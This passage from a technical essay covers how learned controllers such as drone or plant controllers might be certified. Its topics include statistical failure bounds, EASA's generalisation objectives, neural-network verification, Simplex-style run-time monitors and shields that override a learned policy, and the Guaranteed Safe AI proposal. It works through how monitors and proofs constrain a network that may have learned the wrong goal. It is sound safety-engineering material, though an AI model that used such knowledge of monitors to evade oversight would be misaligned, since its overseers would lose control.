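They also assume that the simulator gives rare conditions their correct probabilities. If the real standard deviation of the gusts is 10% larger than in the simulator, a gust strong enough to cause the first kind of crash is nearly ten times as likely. Measuring how often extreme gusts occur requires long records of real weather, so rare-event simulation reduces the number of flights more than it reduces the need for real data.

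### Conservative Bayesian inference

Under the second premise, failure-free trials are the only evidence. An assessor may also have reasons for confidence before the test, such as the quality of the development process or a mathematical proof about part of the system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, 2011) develops a cautious way to include such reasons. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars.

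An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution over failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below ε". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be a higher rate that the assessor can accept. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system has its best chance of passing the test. After t failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

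θ exp(−εt) / [θ exp(−εt) + (1 − θ) exp(−pt)]

The table shows the failure-free hours needed to reach 99% confidence when ε is a tenth of p:

| Prior confidence θ | Required rate 10⁻⁵ per hour | Required rate 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 511,000 | 5.1 billion |
| 90% | 266,000 | 2.7 billion |
| 98% | 78,000 | 0.8 billion |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the required test is a little over half as long as the 4.6 billion hours of the standard calculation. With 98%, a test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ is fairly short, but a test for 10⁻⁹ is still impossible. An assessor who starts with 99% confidence has assumed the conclusion. If ε equals p, no amount of testing adds confidence under the most pessimistic prior.

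The method is most useful at moderate failure rates, where it shows how much each source of evidence contributes. It mainly assumes that somebody can justify the value of θ without looking at the test results. For conventional software, assessors have decades of service records that give them some basis for judging a development process, but they have no comparable record for deep networks trained by reinforcement learning.

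### Releasing a system in stages

A fleet in service accumulates hours much faster than a test programme, so a manufacturer could start with a few machines and add more as the record grows. California uses this approach for driverless cars, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A regulator can also stop a release, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended Cruise's permits after one of the company's driverless cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

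A failure-free record is never enough statistical evidence that an equally long period of further operation will be failure-free. After a fleet has run for n hours without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 4.6/n per hour, at 99% confidence. If it then runs for another n hours, the expected number of failures in that period could be as high as 4.6. To keep the expected number below 0.01, an operator with a million failure-free hours could add only about 2,200 more before recalculating the limit.

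Nobody expands a fleet that slowly, so the early stages need a different justification, which for cars is usually a comparison with human drivers. Kalra and Groves (2017) argued in *The Enemy of Good* that releasing driverless cars when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver would generally save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula behind Kalra and Paddock's table, so a regulator would have to infer such a small improvement from less serious crashes.

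Staged release also has to deal with the fourth premise, because manufacturers improve their systems between stages. When each stage uses new software, hours from earlier stages count only if someone can argue that the new version is no worse than the old. Aviation regulators avoid part of the problem by accepting only frozen networks. EASA rejects any application that continues to learn in operation, and the FAA also plans to begin with static models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's approach also requires an analysis of the effects whenever a manufacturer changes the computer that runs an approved network.

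Operating conditions can change even when the network is frozen. As the previous section showed, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.01 could raise a failure rate of one in a million to 0.157%. The same shift can raise a rate of one in a billion to about 0.08%, nearly 800,000 times as high. A claim of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate therefore needs an equally strong argument that the operating conditions will stay the same.

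### EASA's requirements for generalisation

EASA is unusual among regulators in explicitly asking for generalisation bounds. The requirement grew out of a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss autonomous-flight software company, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing-guidance system as its example. EASA describes the project's report as the first major step in defining "learning assurance", the machine-learning counterpart of the development process for conventional software.

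The report laid out this process as a W. Engineers define requirements for the data, collect and check the data, plan the training, train the network, and evaluate it on a separate test set. They then transfer the network to the aircraft's computer, test it again, and independently verify that they used the data correctly. In a presentation of the report, EASA called a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance.

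Drawing on the report's discouraging findings about theoretical bounds, EASA writes in its concept paper that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the manufacturer has an unreasonable amount of training data. The agency does not rule out using sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

A second joint project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a network that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) says that engineers must check that inputs come from the expected distribution before they can guarantee performance on new data. It also warns that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless engineers control the process carefully.

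Issue 2 of the concept paper contains two objectives on the subject:

- Objective LM-04: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."
- Objective LM-14 asks the manufacturer to check the bounds it proposed under LM-04 against the test data.

Neither objective sets a maximum gap or a confidence level. As an example, EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension:

gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

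For the example network with 71,682 weights, this formula gives a gap of 0.1 with about 52 million samples, while the standard form used earlier required 617 million. EASA's figure is lower because its version omits the constants of the standard form, which makes it suitable for rough comparisons but not for a certificate.

In the meantime, the agency suggests held-out bounds, which require a large test set as well as the training data. But this leaves the purpose of LM-14 unclear, because if a manufacturer calculates the bound from the test set, checking it against the same set provides no new evidence. An independent check would need another test set.

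A bound on the network's error also does not by itself bound the aircraft's failure rate. EASA (2024), in slides on a research project about these objectives, states that the guarantees may support the safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe. How the network's error rate relates to the aircraft's failure rate depends on how the rest of the system uses the network. Suppose that a landing system fails only if the network misreads five camera images in a row, and that it misreads 1% of all images. If the errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 10⁻¹⁰. But consecutive images look almost the same, so an error in one makes an error in the next much more likely. The safety case therefore needs evidence about runs of errors, which a bound on the average error does not provide.

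From May 2022 to May 2024, the MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to meet the objectives. Its aviation examples were speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage on aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that the bounds they selected were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also found that some measures based on the size of the weights get worse as generalisation improves. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

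The FAA's approach is different but leads to similar evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that a draft industry standard emphasises the development process over the finished product. The FAA expects manufacturers to state requirements for the deployed network's properties, including its expected error and the statistical confidence in its output, and to show that the network meets them. A held-out test can supply both figures.

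### Reinforcement learning and the pending aviation rules

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA describes reinforcement learning but leaves controllers trained with it to a later update. The paper also covers only systems that assist people or work under their full oversight, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. A drone that flies itself would belong to Level 3, advanced automation.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, according to a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The consultation lasted ten weeks. EASA announced that the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. The issue is still a proposal, and a concept paper is guidance rather than law.

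Formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act, and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it was planned for 2026.

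The draft industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has a similar limit on severity. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that its first release was planned for mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D, because the working group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. Both regulators take part in the group. The rules under development therefore offer no agreed way to certify a learned controller whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

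### A learned controller in a chemical plant

Outside aviation, at least one company has put a controller trained by reinforcement learning into regular use on physical equipment. In March 2023, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced that a chemical plant would permanently adopt one for a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The controller adjusts valves that experienced operators had set by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage the task. Its learning algorithm uses kernel functions, an older technique than deep networks.

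The companies based the decision on a field trial in which the controller first ran the column for 35 consecutive days, from January to February 2022. It resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and by the time of the announcement the trial had lasted almost a year. The companies reported that product quality was stable and that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control.

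This test is very short compared with what would be needed to show the failure rates required in aviation. If the controller had no dangerous failures in the first 840 hours, the upper bound on its failure rate is one per 182 hours, at 99% confidence. A full year (8,760 hours) without a dangerous failure would lower the bound to one per 1,900 hours, which meets the aviation limit for minor failures but is about 50 times the limit for major ones. Both calculations treat the hours as independent, although a column runs continuously and its state changes slowly.

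The evidence may still have been enough for this decision. A poor valve setting normally wastes steam or spoils some product, and chemical plants usually have shutdown systems that work independently of the controller. If those systems prevent the dangerous outcomes, the owner only needs to know that the controller performs well enough to be worth using. However, the trial took place in one plant, so it counts as a single environment under the definitions used here and gives no statistical guarantee for other columns.

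## Formal verification and run-time safeguards

A drone can have a simple controller that takes over when the learned one is about to do something dangerous, much as a chemical plant has independent shutdown systems. The simple controller needs a very strong guarantee, which formal verification can provide by proving that a property holds for every state in a region. The bounds discussed so far limit only an average over samples. The proof uses no random sample, so it has no δ and no margin that shrinks with more data. However, it applies to a mathematical model of the machine, so engineers still need evidence that the model is right.

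### Lyapunov functions, barriers and reachable sets

Suppose a drone flies down a straight corridor. Let x be its sideways distance from the centre line in metres, with the drone hitting a wall if x goes above 1 or below −1. Ten times a second, the controller chooses a sideways speed u, and a gust moves the drone by a further distance w of at most 5 cm:

next x = x + 0.1u + w

The controller is a tiny neural network with two ReLUs:

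u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

This is a roundabout way of writing u = −x, so the next position is 0.9x + w.

A Lyapunov function proves that a machine settles at a target state. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Without gusts, V = x² works here because each step multiplies it by 0.81, so the drone returns to the centre line from anywhere between the walls. The set of starting states from which a machine reaches its target is called its region of attraction.

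Gusts keep the drone from settling exactly, but a barrier certificate can still prove that it avoids the walls. The certificate is a function h that is zero or positive in a set of safe states and negative outside it, together with a proof that no step leads out of the set. For the corridor, h = 1 − |x| works. A drone that starts a step at most 1 metre from the centre ends it at most 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 metres away. The same argument applies to every later step, so the drone stays safe for a flight of any length.

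A reachable set contains every state the machine could be in after a given number of steps. If the drone starts within 20 cm of the centre, it is within 23 cm after one step and 25.7 cm after two, and it never gets more than 50 cm away. For most machines, engineers cannot calculate this set exactly, so they use a larger set that is certain to contain it.

### How a program checks a network

Nobody can test every value of x, so verification programs calculate limits on the network's output over a range of inputs. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, treats each part of the calculation separately. If x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so u appears to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The method ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

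A better method puts straight lines above and below each ReLU. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2. Similar lines for the other ReLU show that u is within 0.5 of −x. If the program also splits the range at zero, each ReLU is a straight line on either half and the limits are exact. With gusts included, the methods give these limits:

| Method | Furthest possible next position |
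|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.15 m |
| Straight-line bounds | 1.00 m |
| Straight-line bounds after splitting at zero | 0.95 m |

The drone is safe, but interval arithmetic fails to prove it. The straight-line bounds prove it only narrowly, and they are still too loose to prove the Lyapunov condition near the centre line without a split.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how a leading program applies these ideas to controllers. It treats the machine's equations, the controller and the Lyapunov or barrier function as one large formula and works as follows:

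1. It searches for a state that violates the condition. If it finds one, the condition is false.
2. Otherwise, it calculates straight-line bounds over the whole region. If these prove the condition, it stops.
3. If they are inconclusive, it splits the region into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation and the search on each, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown", which says nothing about whether the controller is safe.

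Loose bounds do more harm in reachability calculations because the errors compound. With interval arithmetic, the calculated set for the drone that starts within 20 cm of the centre reaches the walls after eight steps (0.8 seconds). *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, notes that this problem restricts closed-loop reachability tools to finite time horizons. Barrier certificates avoid it because the program checks only one step from each safe state.

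### From ACAS Xu to closed loops

The standard early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers trained 45 neural networks to replace a table of advice that was too large for the aircraft's computer. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program to check properties of these networks, such as that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

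The networks are still part of the annual verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, and that there are 186 combinations of network and property to check. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

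These checks cover only the network's advice. A closed-loop proof must also cover how the aircraft moves when it follows that advice, and most published examples are small. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns the Lyapunov stability of a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and uses networks with 275 parameters. Another contains certificates for control systems with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests a method for computing reachable sets on a quadrotor with six state variables, linear dynamics and a controller of about 1,400 parameters.

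The number of state variables can be an obstacle as well as the number of parameters. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified concern small changes to particular images. A stability proof has to cover a whole region of states, and the number of boxes needed to cover that region can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into 20 parts gives 400 boxes for two variables, 64 million for six and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve.

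Special structure can remove this limit. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. The method requires a monotone system, in which raising any state variable never lowers any state variable later. A drone that steers back to its path is not monotone when its state variables are position and velocity, because a displacement to the right later produces a velocity to the left.

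Verification has also become faster. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report that their method was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older general-purpose solver, on the systems they could formally verify.

### Certificates learned from samples

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is hard for a complicated machine, so researchers often train a second neural network to act as one. If the machine's equations are known, the training needs no guarantee of its own, because a verification program can check the finished function over the whole region. Engineers commonly alternate between searching for states that violate the condition and retraining the network on them, until the search finds no more.

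Without the final check, the generalisation problem returns, because a function may satisfy the Lyapunov condition at every sampled state and violate it between them. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) simulated a quadrotor from a million random starting states in its proposed region of attraction. The quadrotor reached its target every time, which the paper describes as strong empirical support rather than proof. If the starting states were independent and played no part in choosing the region, the failure rate under the simulated disturbance is at most 4.6 in a million with 99% confidence (exact binomial bound), but there could still be a small set of starting states from which the quadrotor fails.

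In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) studied what can be proved from samples when the machine's equations are unknown. Their method records n runs from random starting states and looks for a function that satisfies the condition with some margin throughout every run. They proved that the probability of a violation in a new run is then at most of order k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters in the class of candidate functions. This bound shrinks faster than the usual 1/√n because the chosen function has no violations in the sample.

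The proof uses Rademacher complexity, so the size of the network matters again. With k = 10,000 and all omitted factors set to 1, a limit of 1% would require a million runs. One omitted factor is the cube of ln n, which is about 2,600 for a million runs, so the actual number could be far higher.

Boffi and colleagues therefore estimated the violation rate in their experiments from held-out runs. In one experiment, they simulated a four-legged robot that used a hand-tuned controller to recover from random pushes. They trained a Lyapunov function on 50,000 runs and tested it on 10,000 others. A violation meant that the function failed to decrease at some step, whether or not the robot fell. Over 30 repetitions, the median 99%-confidence upper limit on the violation rate was 1.11%. When they instead held back a tenth of the 50,000 runs for testing, the limit was 1.99%.

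Boffi and colleagues also converted a small probability of violation into a statement about every state in a region, except for a ball around the target. With p state variables, halving the radius of this ball takes about 4^p times as much data, which is 16 times for two variables and 4,096 times for six. They say this exponential growth is unavoidable without assuming more structure. The conversion also assumes that runs starting close together stay close together. That is already a strong form of stability, and much of what an assessor would want the certificate to prove.

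### Combining verified regions with test results

A proof that covers only some of the situations a policy will meet can also tighten a statistical bound. In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) consider a frozen classifier that is proven to make no errors in a region of inputs that has probability p. They derive a smaller margin than Hoeffding's inequality gives for the same test set.

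The improvement is modest. They report that p = 0.21 halves the margin for 100 test examples at 95% confidence, but their formulas reduce it by only about 9% to 11%. The table containing this claim repeats the figures from another table on confidence levels, which suggests a mistake. Their closed formula reduces the margin by only about 29% even when p is 1 and the true error must be zero.

Engineers can gain much more from a proof by testing only the environments it doesn't cover. Suppose a proof covers 90% of a drone's environments. Failures can happen only in the other 10%, so the overall failure rate is one tenth of the rate there. If the drone completes 1,000 tests drawn from that 10% without a failure, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.046% at 99% confidence. That is one tenth of the limit from 1,000 failure-free tests drawn from all the environments without using the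 proof. The proof would hardly lower that limit, because only about 100 of those tests would fall outside the verified region.

This calculation requires a lower limit on p. Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating p from a separate sample with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which adds a small probability of error to the result. They leave practical tests of the method to future work.

### Overriding the learned controller

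A backup controller can guarantee safety without any proof about the learned network. Lui Sha and others developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor lets the high-performance controller act only while the simple one could still prevent an accident.

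In the corridor, the controller u = −x can serve as the backup, since the barrier certificate proves that it keeps the drone between the walls. A large neural network proposes the commands. Before each step, the monitor calculates how far from the centre the network's command could take the drone in the worst gust. If that distance is at most 1 metre, the drone follows the network. Otherwise it follows the backup for that step.

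For example, suppose the drone is 80 cm from the centre and the network outputs a command to move at 2 metres per second towards the nearer wall. The drone could end up 105 cm from the centre, so the monitor rejects the command. The backup steers inwards instead, and the drone ends the step at most 77 cm from the centre. Whichever controller acts, the drone ends each step in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, so by induction it never hits a wall.

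Shielding applies a similar check to reinforcement learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues calculated in advance which actions are safe in each state of a simplified model. The shield either offers the agent only those actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It can run during and after training, so the agent can explore without causing the accidents that the model covers. An agent trained this way may rely on the shield, and engineers then cannot safely remove it.

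The proof for the corridor holds for any learned network, whatever its size and even if it has learned the wrong goal. The network's statistical guarantee only has to cover performance, such as how often the drone reaches its destination. A failure rate of a few per cent may be acceptable for that, and a few hundred tests can establish it. If engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat the performance tests, but the safety proof still holds as long as the backup, the monitor and the machine stay the same.

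### What the safety proof still assumes

The strict requirement on the crash rate now applies to the assumptions behind the proof. In the corridor example, the proof assumes that gusts never move the drone by more than 5 cm in a step. A five-second flight has 50 steps, so to keep the chance of a stronger gust below one in 100,000 per flight, the chance per step must be at most about one in five million. Engineers can study gusts without testing the network, but they still need long weather records, as they do for rare-event simulation.

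Learning theory is also relevant again if the model of the machine is learned. In the competition's stability problem, the quadrotor's dynamics are a neural network trained to approximate the usual equations. A proof about that network does not apply to a real quadrotor unless someone also bounds the difference between the two. Measuring the difference at sampled states does not bound it at the states in between, and the same problem arises with a learned Lyapunov function.

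Sensors cause similar difficulties. If the drone's position reading may be wrong by 10 cm, the monitor must keep the drone a further 10 cm from the walls. If the sensor misses a glass wall, no fixed allowance is enough. Verification of camera-based controllers often relies on a second network that generates the images. In one competition problem, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the image generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A proof for this system covers only the images that the generator can produce.

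The backup must also have enough time and space to act. The drone in the corridor can change its sideways speed instantly, but a real drone has momentum. If it flies towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop, so the monitor must intervene before the drone gets that close. For a more complicated machine, finding all the recoverable states is hard, and a proof may cover only a few of them. In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), the size of one inner region depends on a threshold. For a quadrotor, samples showed no violation up to a threshold of 0.0019, but the program could verify the region only up to 0.0002 before it reached its computing limit. A monitor that accepted only the verified states would intervene in many states that are probably safe.

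Verification programs can also contain bugs. Their calculations often assume exact arithmetic, whereas the network runs on rounded arithmetic. The verification competition VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with deliberately hidden violations to catch programs that wrongly claim a proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

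- A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model, or gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The corridor is a very small example. Its world model is the equation for the drone's motion and the limit on gusts, its specification is that the drone never hits a wall, and its verifier is the program that checks the barrier certificate.

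Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the harms that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof about symbols does not give a strong guarantee about the physical world. He also argued that many threats from advanced AI involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model in enough detail. By contrast, the corridor model needs only one state variable and a limit on gusts.

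Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that the model need not be complete. The necessary detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and the model can overstate dangers where it is uncertain. This answer is convincing for a drone in a corridor, where engineers can choose a generous limit for gusts, but less so for an AI system that gives medical or political advice, because a model that allowed for every possible human reaction would probably rule out almost any useful answer. The proposal also allows several world models with a probability for each, but then the guarantee depends on how good those probabilities are.

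Guaranteed safe AI is still a research programme. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme in this area led by Dalrymple. Recent work supports one hope behind this research, that AI can do much of the work of producing proofs. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose certificates for control systems, then checks them with a solver or with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The language model does not have to be reliable, because the checker rejects wrong certificates. The program that came second in VNN-COMP 2026 was written largely with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, over two months. But in both cases the equations and specifications for the problems were already written, and for most uses of AI nobody has yet written either.
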